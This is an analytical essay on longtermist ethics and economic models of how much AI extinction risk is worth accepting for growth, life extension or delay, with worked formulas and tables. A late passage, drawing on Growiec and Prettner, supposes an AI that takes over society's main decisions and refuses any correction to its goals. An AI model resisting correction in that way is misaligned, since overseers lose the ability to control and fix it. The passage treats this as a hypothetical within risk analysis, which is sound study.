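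Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, put numbers on this idea. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, there is room for 10^16 lives of about 100 years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, then saves on average

10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8

or 100 million lives. If people settle other star systems and most future minds run on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises to at least 10^52 lives. Even with only a 1% chance that this estimate is right, he wrote, cutting the risk by 1 in 10^20 would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His figures actually give 10^30 lives, which is ten billion times more than that.)

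These sums assume that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Toby Ord made a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six and described a future beside which "all of history thus far will seem the merest prelude". Mogensen notes that Ord was writing about what humanity could achieve, without predicting that it will.

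Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill generalized the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are also close to the best for the far future. They use the distribution of malaria bed nets as a rough upper limit on how much good money can do in the near future, and argue that work on existential risk can do more.

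Others accept Parfit's reasoning but doubt that extinction is a special case. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden point out that a disaster with survivors may also lower the population permanently. If a disaster made every later generation 1% smaller, it would eliminate 1% of all future lives, and preventing a hundred such disasters would be worth about as much as preventing extinction. A regulator who counts future lives would then need very strict limits for some survivable disasters too.

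### How much delay a small cut in risk is worth

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling space quickly. Our local supercluster of galaxies has roughly 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each one, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

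The exchange rate is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the settled future would last T years, with the same number of people throughout. A delay of d years loses a share d/T of it, and cutting the risk of extinction by Δ gains a share of at least Δ. The two are equal when

d = Δ × T

With T at a billion years and Δ at 1%, d is 10 million years. The number of people around each star cancels out, so the exchange rate depends on how long the future lasts and not on how crowded it is.

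By the same arithmetic, cutting existential risk by one in a billion would justify a year's delay. A regulator who accepted this would hold back a new technology for ten years to reduce that risk by one in 100 million. Bostrom's maxim for utilitarians was therefore to minimize existential risk and give speed a much lower priority.

This assumes that waiting is safe. Ord puts the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. If the new technology would eliminate that risk, each year of delay would lose a millionth of the future in expectation, a thousand times more than the lost year. To be worthwhile, the delay would then have to reduce the extinction risk from the technology by at least one in a million for every year of waiting. Someone who counts all future generations in full could favor speed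 if the technology would protect humanity against larger dangers.

### A limit of 1 in 10^20

In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) tried to quantify the extinction risk that duties to later generations allow, using three criteria: fairness, "unfinished business" and "maintaining options". The acceptable risks he derived were all at or below 1 in 10^20.

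On the unfinished business view, extinction would cut humanity off in the middle of important projects. Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) distinguishes this from the loss of future welfare, and notes that people began to abolish legal hierarchies barely 200 years ago and decoded the human genome only about 20 years ago. Maintaining options means that later generations should be able to explore their own paths, as Tonn and Tonn later put it in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (2025).

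None of these duties comes with a probability attached, so a number requires further assumptions. Some illustrations (which are not Tonn's own calculations) show how much depends on them:

- Fairness might mean that the present generation may cost its successors no more than a thousandth of a life on average. With 10^17 future lives, the limit is 10^−3 / 10^17, or 1 in 10^20. With 10^52 future lives, it is 1 in 10^55.
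- Unfinished business suggests a length of time. If humanity needs a billion years and should have a 99% chance of getting them, the yearly risk has to stay below about 1 in 10^11. A yearly limit of 1 in 10^20 would give the same confidence for some 70 million times the present age of the universe.
- Keeping options open is harder to quantify, because extinction would end every option at once. The duty explains why that would be bad, but not how small a chance of it is small enough.

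If Tonn's figure is read as a yearly limit, Ord's estimate of natural risk is 10^14 times as high, so humanity has probably never met the limit. A technology that removed the natural risk but added a risk of 1 in 10^15 would also exceed the limit, even though it would make humanity far safer. *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2014) lists six levels of action that societies should take depending on the risk, from doing nothing to a war footing in which whole economies are organized around preventing extinction.

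### If every century is dangerous

The calculations so far assume that humanity can expect a very long future if it survives the danger in question. David Thorstad questions this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. His argument doesn't require rejecting the total view or discounting later welfare.

Suppose each century of human life is worth v, and each carries the same chance r of extinction. Humanity completes the first century with probability 1 − r, the second with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is

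V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + …

Everything after the first term is the whole series again, multiplied by 1 − r. So V = v(1 − r) + (1 − r)V, which gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

A high background risk lowers the stakes because people who survive one danger will probably soon die of another. Suppose a regulator could remove all risk of extinction for this century only. If the background risk is 20% per century, humanity would get one certain century plus an expected four more, instead of four in total. If the risk is 2%, the expected total would rise from 49 centuries to 50. The gain is one century either way, so each percentage point removed is worth more when the background risk is low. A cut of one point is worth 0.01v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the background risk per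 century. That comes to five years at a background risk of 20% and 50 years at 2%.

At a risk of 20% per century, reducing the risk from a technology by one percentage point would justify delaying it by about five years, compared with 10 million years in Bostrom's estimate. Getting the technology's benefits a year sooner would justify an added risk of about 0.2%. That is two million times the one-in-a-billion threshold implied by Bostrom's estimate, even though both figures count every future life in full.

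Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are worth more, as they might be if people settle space. If the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as this one and the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth half as much as this century. If value grows with the square of N, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as this century, and with the cube, about 60 times. When the risk is 0.2% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50, about 50,000 and about 75 million times as much as this century in the three cases. Fast growth therefore raises the value of reducing risk far more for someone who thinks humanity is fairly safe.

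*Extinction risk and longtermism*, which rejects Thorstad's conclusion, notes that economists have long discounted the future because humanity might not survive. The Stern Review put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year, which would give humanity another 1,000 years on average. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses an economic model to reach a result close to Thorstad's. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction risk threatens the children too, so it makes people more impatient in every case the model covers.

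### Is the danger temporary?

Many people who think the present risk is high expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. If humanity survived this period, it could be safe for a very long time.

Thorstad models this as N dangerous centuries followed by a constant lower risk. Cutting this century's risk r by a fraction f is then worth mainly

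f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

which is the amount of risk removed, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. The table gives the value, in centuries, of reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
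| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

In the most favorable case, 160 centuries of delay for two percentage points is 8,000 years per point. To get back to 10 million years per point with two dangerous centuries, the later risk would have to fall to about 1 in 12 million per century, unless later centuries are worth more than this one. That is less than a thousandth of Ord's estimate of natural risk alone.

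Thorstad thinks the reasons to expect such a fall are weak. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, for instance by acting as one. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so the government of a united world would answer to less than seven times as many people as either of theirs does. Voters would also probably reject a government much more patient than they are. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but Ord attributes nearly all the risk to human activity, and an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI could reach Mars too. Greater wealth might lead societies to spend more on safety, but Thorstad replies that technology drives the main risks and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one toward it.

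He leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a large omission if his argument is applied to AI. If humanity can't become safe without AI, then building it could secure the long future as well as destroy it.

A further difficulty for Thorstad is that nobody knows what the risk will be in later centuries. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century and a 10% chance that it soon falls to one in a million. The expected future is then

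0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 999,999 ≈ 100,000 centuries

*The discount rate is not zero* illustrates this with a more exotic danger, that our world is a simulation someone might shut down. If there is a one in ten chance that such a lasting risk exists, the expected future loses at most a tenth of its value. Similarly, when discount rates for nuclear waste were uncertain, nearly all the present value came from the lowest rate. A regulator would have to be almost certain the danger will last before valuing the future at four centuries. But nearly all the value in this example comes from a scenario the regulator considers unlikely.

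### Neutral lives and critical levels

Earlier, a person-affecting view kept the loss from extinction at eight billion lives by leaving later people out of the sum. Mogensen shows that leaving them out is not so simple. Suppose Anna would have a welfare of 5 in a world without Ben. Compare three outcomes:

| Outcome | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

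If adding a life worth living is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because its total welfare is higher and shared equally. So C can't be worse than A, even though Anna is worse off and Ben's existence was supposed to make no difference. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because adding a neutral life can cancel out something bad.

If neutral lives can cancel bad ones, the procreation asymmetry no longer implies that every future generation is bad just because each will include some wretched lives. But neutral lives can cancel good things too. By similar reasoning, a world with Anna at 6 and Ben at 1 is no better than one with Anna alone at 5. Preventing extinction would save eight billion people, but it would also bring many later people into existence, and their neutral lives might cancel the good of saving the eight billion. Someone who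 holds this view may be unable to say that survival is better than extinction, let alone calculate a break-even risk.

Critical-level views also have a problem when the future is very large. Part of their appeal is that setting a bar above zero avoids what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which follows from the total view: a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. But the bar applies to welfare over a whole life, so even a happy life can fall below it if it is short. Mogensen considers economist Robin Hanson's imagined future, in which copies of human minds run on computers and many exist only for the minutes or hours a task takes. If an 80-year life scores 60, an equally happy copy that lasts an hour scores less than 0.0001. With the bar at 50, each copy counts as almost minus 50. An economy with trillions of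 them would be a catastrophe on this view, though it might be excellent on the total view.

Even on the total view, the value of human survival depends partly on how it affects wild animals. Mogensen cites an estimate that the numbers of land vertebrates fell by 28% on average over 40 years. If wild animals mostly have good lives, this decline counts against human survival, and the large estimates of future lives leave that harm out. If their lives are mostly bad, the decline counts in favor of survival. Biologists and philosophers don't agree on which is true.

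### If the future is bad on balance

If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, a fall in confidence from 51% to 49% is enough to reverse the case against extinction. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives, a fall from 50.0001% to 49.9999% is enough.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, objects to preventing extinction regardless of the consequences, without relying on such a sum. He thinks it is especially wrong to expose some people to a risk of terrible suffering for what he calls a pure benefit, one that doesn't relieve anything bad. For example, getting an injured person to a hospital can justify driving fast and putting pedestrians at slight risk, but making someone's pleasure more intense cannot. Creating happy people may be a pure benefit, and a larger future could also contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Knutsson concludes that we should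 generally limit measures against extinction to those that don't increase the risk of such suffering.

*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* summarizes a more hopeful argument. The best and worst futures matter most, and the best are more likely because powerful agents are more likely to aim at good things than at bad ones. This is plausible for outcomes that someone intends, but future suffering could be a side effect of other goals, as animal suffering is in factory farming.

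Caution doesn't settle the matter in favor of survival either. Lara Buchak has developed a theory of choice for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes. They start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement, multiplied by less than its probability. Suppose they square the probability, and the future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 trillion lives and a 40% chance of being worth minus 100 trillion. They value it at

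−100 + 0.6^2 × 200 = −28 trillion lives

and would prefer extinction unless their confidence in a good future exceeded about 71%. Buchak argues that people choosing on behalf of later generations should be very cautious in this sense. Richard Pettigrew drew the conclusion that, if so, someone who cares only about the moral value of outcomes should prefer extinction. Mogensen disputes both Buchak's requirement and Pettigrew's model.

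### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Suppose a government can either save a billion people for certain or reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20. On Bostrom's larger estimate, discounted to 1%, the second option saves 10^30 lives on average, so the government should let the billion die. This would be true even if the second option had only a one in a billion chance of working. Many philosophers see this as a reason to reject the method, and call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of enormous value decide everything. Their objection applies to limits as low as Tonn's, but not to a 10% risk of killing everyone alive, because that risk isn't tiny and its harm doesn't depend on the far future.

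Decision theory gives the objection some support. Suppose a gamble saves two lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one life to the expected number saved, so that number is infinite. Someone who maximizes expected lives saved would prefer the gamble to any result it could produce, and would give up even a billion saved lives for another try. As Mogensen explains, the standard axioms of rational choice, extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, rule out this preference by requiring a limit on how much any outcome can matter.

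A ceiling would also stop the break-even risk from falling indefinitely. If no loss can count for more than 80 trillion lives, a technology that would save 80 million lives has a break-even risk of at least one in a million, however large the future. But someone has to choose the ceiling, and making it a thousand times higher would lower that minimum to about one in a billion.

It also makes the value of human survival depend on what is happening elsewhere in the universe. As total value approaches the ceiling, extra lives count for less and less. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^20 Earth-like planets in the observable universe. If many of them are full of happy creatures, the universe may already be close to the ceiling, and humanity's survival would add very little. If they contain mostly misery, extra lives can instead count for more and more as the total rises, and a rational agent should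 then welcome gambles with humanity's future. Mogensen thinks these effects could be negligible in ordinary decisions but still matter for one as large as human survival. A regulator setting AI risk thresholds could therefore need to consider how much life exists on other planets and how well it fares.

Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off would avoid that, but the result would depend on how the regulator divides up decisions. With a cut-off of one in a million, a regulator would ignore the risk from a system with a one in two million chance of killing everyone. If it assessed a thousand such systems one at a time, it would approve them all, even though their combined risk would be about 0.05%, or four million expected deaths among people now alive. The cut-off would not allow it to ignore that risk if it assessed the systems together.

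## Economists' models of growth against extinction

Risk limits based on expected deaths or on duties to later generations mostly leave out what people would gain from a dangerous technology. Economists who model AI start with that gain and ask how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a single formula and gets answers ranging from about 1% to 99%.

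### Jones's cutoff

Jones imagines a planner who wants the greatest total welfare and can adopt an AI once and for all. With probability δ the AI kills everyone immediately. Otherwise it is safe, and growth in consumption per person rises from 2% to 10% a year. The planner should adopt it if

(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

where U is the discounted welfare of everyone who lives from now on. The highest risk worth taking is therefore

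δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

This equals the break-even risk, B/(B + L), where the loss L is the welfare people would have had without AI and the gain B is the welfare AI would add.

To calculate U, Jones has to say how much welfare people get from consumption. That depends on curvature, written γ, the same quantity that appears in the Ramsey formula for discount rates. To someone twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much at a curvature of 1 (known as log utility), a quarter as much at 2 and an eighth at 3. For a curvature of 2, the welfare from one year of life is

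u = ū − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and being dead counts as zero. The constant ū determines how good it is to be alive at all.

Jones sets ū from what people pay for safety. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. At today's consumption, extra consumption adds welfare at a rate of one unit per $40,000, so a year of life must be worth six units, which makes ū equal to 7.

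Jones discounts future welfare at 2% a year in effect. Half of that is time preference minus the birth rate (births lower the rate because more people will be there to benefit), and the other half is the death rate. As people get richer, the term 1/c shrinks at the rate of growth. Per person alive today, the totals are

U(without AI) = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

U(with AI) = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

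and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Jones repeated the calculation for other curvatures, for an AI that also halves the death rate, and for a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite at once:

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
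| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The cutoff falls so steeply between 1 and 2 because any curvature above 1 puts a ceiling on welfare. At a curvature of 2, the average American already gets six units of welfare a year out of a possible seven. Infinite wealth would make each year only a sixth better, which is too little to justify a large risk of killing everyone. At a curvature of exactly 1 there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing, and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1. At 1.5, a common estimate, his formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for an AI that brings 10% growth.

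The economist Philip Trammell observes that new products can raise the ceiling (reported in Houlden 2024, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*). A thousand years ago, even someone with unlimited wealth could not buy an antibiotic. If AI led to goods that nobody can buy today at any price, a curvature estimated from present-day choices would understate the gain.

The cutoff also depends on whose consumption goes into the formula. At a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of their own consumption to somebody who consumes half the American average, and the cutoff for 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 10%. For somebody who consumes twice the average, it falls to 2.4%. For this reason, Jones expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI. The same event would kill both groups, so a single limit has to cover both, and it can't match both groups' preferences.

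Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse and would want a lower cutoff.

### Why patience can raise or lower the cutoff

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff at a curvature of 2 from 4.9% to 29%, because the ceiling limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as being "in the same units", so a planner who doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years can weigh the extra years directly against the chance of losing them all.

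This also affects what happens when the planner gives later generations more weight. Jones lowered time preference minus births from 1% to −0.45%, which makes the far future count for much more. For infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, the gains and losses are:

| What AI brings | Time preference minus births | Gain B | Loss L | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite consumption | 1% | 25 | 325 | 7.1% |
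| Infinite consumption | −0.45% | 39 | 1,234 | 3.1% |
| Infinite consumption, deaths halved | 1% | 142 | 325 | 30% |
| Infinite consumption, deaths halved | −0.45% | 12,766 | 1,234 | 91% |

With less discounting, the loss from extinction is nearly four times as large. The gain from infinite consumption grows by only about half, because at 2% growth people would approach the ceiling anyway, just more slowly. Even with no discounting, this head start is worth 50 units, or about eight years of life at today's standard. Like the benefit of the cure that arrives ten years early, it doesn't grow with the length of the future, so the cutoff for acceptable risk falls toward zero as the discount rate does.

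The gain from lower mortality grows about ninetyfold. Jones holds the number of births per person constant, so a death rate half a percentage point lower makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After 1,000 years, there would be about 150 times as many people as without AI. If the planner hardly discounts those centuries, this difference outweighs the loss of everyone who would have lived without AI.

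Patience need not tighten the limit, even without permanently faster population growth. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and live for a fixed time. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population at any moment. Without discounting, the gain from longer lives equals the loss from extinction, so the cutoff is 50% whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion. This is the earlier formula k/(1 + k), with k equal to 1.

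In a later version of the model, which Houlden summarizes, Jones separated people's discounting of their own lives from society's discounting of later generations. Suppose each person discounts their own future by 1% a year. A lifetime is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 present years, at a death rate of 1%, and 66.7 at half that rate. If AI halved the death rate and brought infinite consumption, the cutoff at a curvature of 2 would be about 27% when society discounts later generations at 1% a year. As society's discount rate approached zero, the cutoff would fall only to 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%. Later generations would come close to the ceiling on welfare even without AI, so they would benefit mainly from living longer.

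All these results assume that, without AI, people would never get the longer lives. If ordinary medical research would halve the death rate within 50 years, AI would bring only a 50-year head start in health as well, and greater concern for the distant future would tighten the limit again. The 91% figure also relies on the total view, because most of its gain comes from additional people. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) tests the effect of this assumption for an AI that doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The tolerable risk was 52% when extra people counted in full, and 8% when their value diminished sharply as the population grew.

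### A much stricter answer

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use almost the same method but reach far stricter limits. They model an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions in society. If its goals match human welfare, consumption grows much faster than the 1.75% a year they assume without the AI. Otherwise, everyone dies immediately.

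With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would tolerate a 45% risk of extinction at a curvature of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. (One passage gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table lists 0.0028 as a probability, and their later discussion correctly gives 0.28%.) They conclude that, with realistic risk aversion, society should generally avoid such an AI unless it is almost completely safe.

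At a curvature of 2, that limit is thousands of times stricter than Jones's 4.9%, even though the AI brings faster growth. The reason lies in how the two papers value being alive. Jones takes the value of a year of life from people's spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and measure consumption C in multiples of that minimum. Their formula for a year's welfare is

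u = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

The value of a year of life, in years of consumption, follows from it:

(C^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ − 1)

The risks in their table imply that they set present consumption at about 47,000 times subsistence. If that consumption is $40,000 a year, as in Jones's model, subsistence is 85 cents a year, which nobody could live on. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth 2 × (√47,000 − 1), or about 430 years' consumption. At a curvature of 2, it is worth about 47,000 years' consumption, or $1.9 billion.

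With these values, people have almost nothing to gain from growth. At a curvature of 2, someone consuming at today's level would already have 99.998% of the highest possible welfare, compared with six-sevenths in Jones's model. A planner would therefore accept almost no risk for greater wealth.

To see how much of the caution comes from this assumption, one can keep Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but set a year of life at six years' consumption. At a curvature of 1.5, present consumption is then 16 times subsistence, and at 2 it is seven times. The tolerable risks become:

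| Curvature | 3% discount rate, published | 3%, recalculated | 0.2% discount rate, published | 0.2%, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% | 88% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% | 0.08% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% | 0.0002% | 1.4% |

At a 3% discount rate, the high value of life makes little difference to the limit at a curvature of 1, but it makes the limit about 57 times stricter at 1.5 and about 6,800 times stricter at 2. Once a year of life has the same value in both papers, Jones's formula gives exactly the same results as the other paper's. The 7.8% is higher than Jones's 4.9% only because it is based on faster growth and a higher discount rate.

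Someone who put the risk of extinction at 1% would therefore reject the AI under the published limits for curvatures of 1.5 and 2, but accept it under all the recalculated limits. Unless curvature is close to 1, the recalculated limits would still rule out an AI with a 50% risk, the estimate Growiec and Prettner attribute to Geoffrey Hinton.

One could defend a much higher value of life by arguing that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary argument that people should fear a shared risk more than an equal personal one, because children can survive a parent but not the end of humanity. But they don't use this argument to justify valuing a year of life at 47,000 years' consumption at a curvature of 2, and it would not explain why that value should drop to about 11 years' consumption at a curvature of 1.

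In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use the same welfare formula but set its units so that a year of life today is worth about four years' consumption, close to an estimate of five for the United States in 2019. With their curvature of 1.5, present consumption is then nine times subsistence. At that value of life, Growiec and Prettner's AI would be worth a 21% risk at the 3% discount rate.

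### Patience in the stricter model

Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their table supports this at a curvature of 1, where reducing the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% nearly doubles the tolerable risk. At a curvature of 2, the same change cuts the tolerable risk to less than a fifth. The recalculation also shows an increase in the first case and a decrease in the second.

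At a curvature of 1, welfare has no ceiling, so the gain from permanently faster consumption growth keeps increasing. As the discount rate approaches zero, the tolerable risk approaches 1 − 1.75/30, or 94%, because welfare in each of the two futures becomes proportional to its growth rate. At a curvature of 2, welfare again has a ceiling, and faster growth only brings it close to that ceiling sooner.

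Another result in the paper shows how much the discount rate matters. At a curvature of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause human extinction, as long as the extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date carries only 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28% risk of losing everything now. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the planner would accept certain extinction even after 63 years, within the lifetimes of many children alive today.

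The 3% rate is high for these models because official discount rates of that size include an allowance for growth. The models apply the rate to welfare itself, and curvature already accounts for people getting richer. If the rate is instead the 0.5% that British guidance uses for pure time preference, the recalculated limit at a curvature of 1.5 falls from 16% to 8.4%.

The curvature estimates have a similar problem. They come mostly from how individuals handle money, and Growiec and Prettner call their use for humanity's attitude to extinction "uncharted territory". Their model also uses one number for both how much people dislike risk and how much they mind consuming less now and more later, though someone could care a lot about one and little about the other. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company heads to make the decision, and suspect that such people are unusually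 willing to take risks.

If society can pay to make AI safer, the planner has another option besides adopting AI or giving it up. At a curvature of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so this sacrifice would keep people about seven years behind where they would otherwise be, though the first years would be very hard. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what such spending would be worth to people alive today.

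### Turning AI off, or waiting

A cutoff for a single, permanent decision leaves out two choices a government might have, which are to use the AI for a limited time and to wait until it is safer. Jones covers the first in a simpler model, where the AI adds growth of g a year and a yearly extinction risk of δ for as long as it runs. Running it for another year makes everyone's later consumption higher by g, and costs δ times the value of life. The planner should keep going until

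value of a year of life = g / δ

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, that means stopping when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. At a curvature of 1, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that the planner runs the AI for 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer, and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. At a curvature of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never starts at any of these curvatures. A year of life is already worth six years' consumption, so the expected loss is 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10% gain.

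The discount rate and population size do not appear in this rule. Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that consumption then stays constant for ever. The gain and the loss both last for the whole future, so a larger future increases both in the same proportion.

Jones's simple model has no growth without AI, so rejecting AI means stagnation. Houlden instead let consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and spread the risk over the time it runs. For near-log utility, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15 in one case and to zero in another. The change mattered much less when AI brought 30% growth, since an extra 2% afterward adds little for people who are already very rich.

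He then considered a six-month pause that would cut a yearly risk of 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause increased total welfare only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the best case, the gain was 3.27% of the value of the future. In the other cases, the delay reduced welfare by more than the added safety raised it, with losses of around 0.4%.

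Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause. If the yearly risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, a 5-year pause reduces it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. His original results recommended no pause at all for many settings. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had settled for solutions that were not the best available, and corrected code found worthwhile pauses in more cases. His assumption that safety improves during a pause is also generous unless somebody uses the time for safety research, as he points out. (Nick Bostrom has since used similar tools to ask when AI should arrive for the good of people alive today.)

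Waiting can be the better choice even when the risk is well below Jones's cutoff. In his case with 10% growth, a curvature of 2 and an effective discount rate of 2%, the cutoff is 4.9%, so an AI with a one-time risk of 2% passes. But postponing it for a year reduces welfare only about as much as adding 0.16 percentage points of extinction risk. If a year of safety work could bring the risk below 1.84%, the planner should wait. At the lower effective discount rate of 0.55%, a cut of 0.05 points would be enough. A regulator who treated 4.9% as permission to go ahead would overlook the option of waiting, because the cutoff compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it.

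### Can faster growth make people safer?

The case for waiting is weaker if the years of waiting are dangerous too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk of extinction, even if it raises the risk in the near term.

Suppose the present level of technology carries a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and humanity will be safe after another 100 years of progress at the current pace. The total risk is about 9.5%. Doubling the pace would shorten the dangerous period to 50 years and reduce the total risk to about 4.9%. If progress stopped, the yearly risk would continue until humanity died out. If no level of technology is ever safe enough, extinction is inevitable at any pace, so faster progress cannot make it more likely.

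This still requires a reason to expect safety later, an assumption Thorstad questioned. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic one. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. In their model, a planner adopts dangerous technology early on because people are poor. Later the planner spends enough on safety to reduce the overall risk, even though technology keeps becoming more dangerous. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea in environmental economics that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

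In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if curvature is above 1. Utility then has a ceiling, which eventually makes a rich society willing to give up wealth for safety. The same ceiling is why Jones's planner won't gamble for wealth.

They illustrate the effect with a curvature of 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year, which keeps rising for about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding extinction from its own technology. A sudden leap equal to ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten dangerous years. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival could accept a one-time extinction risk of up to about 1.1% in exchange for the leap. That limit doesn't depend on how many people the future holds.

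The argument applies most clearly when all technologies speed up together. But AI might speed up the design of dangerous viruses more than the production of vaccines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. They also note that some risks come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If a fixed series of dangerous experiments will be run, running them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping before the worst ones would lower it.

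Jones's AI is a single experiment of that kind, so we have to weigh its risk against the benefit of getting through a dangerous period faster. The Kuznets curve also requires that people can still buy safety when they become rich enough to want it. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, an AI that has taken over might refuse any correction to its goals, and people could no longer choose to spend more on safety. If extinction risk keeps rising with consumption after such a takeover, their planner would never accept the AI at a curvature of 1.5, though that result again uses the very high value they place on a year of life.

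## Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Jones's planner would accept a much larger risk of extinction for longer lives than for greater wealth. The main benefit in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is also longer life. He asks when superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) should arrive if all that matters is how long and how well people alive today will live. His answer is often "soon", which surprised readers who knew his earlier argument that a small cut in extinction risk is worth millions of years of delay.

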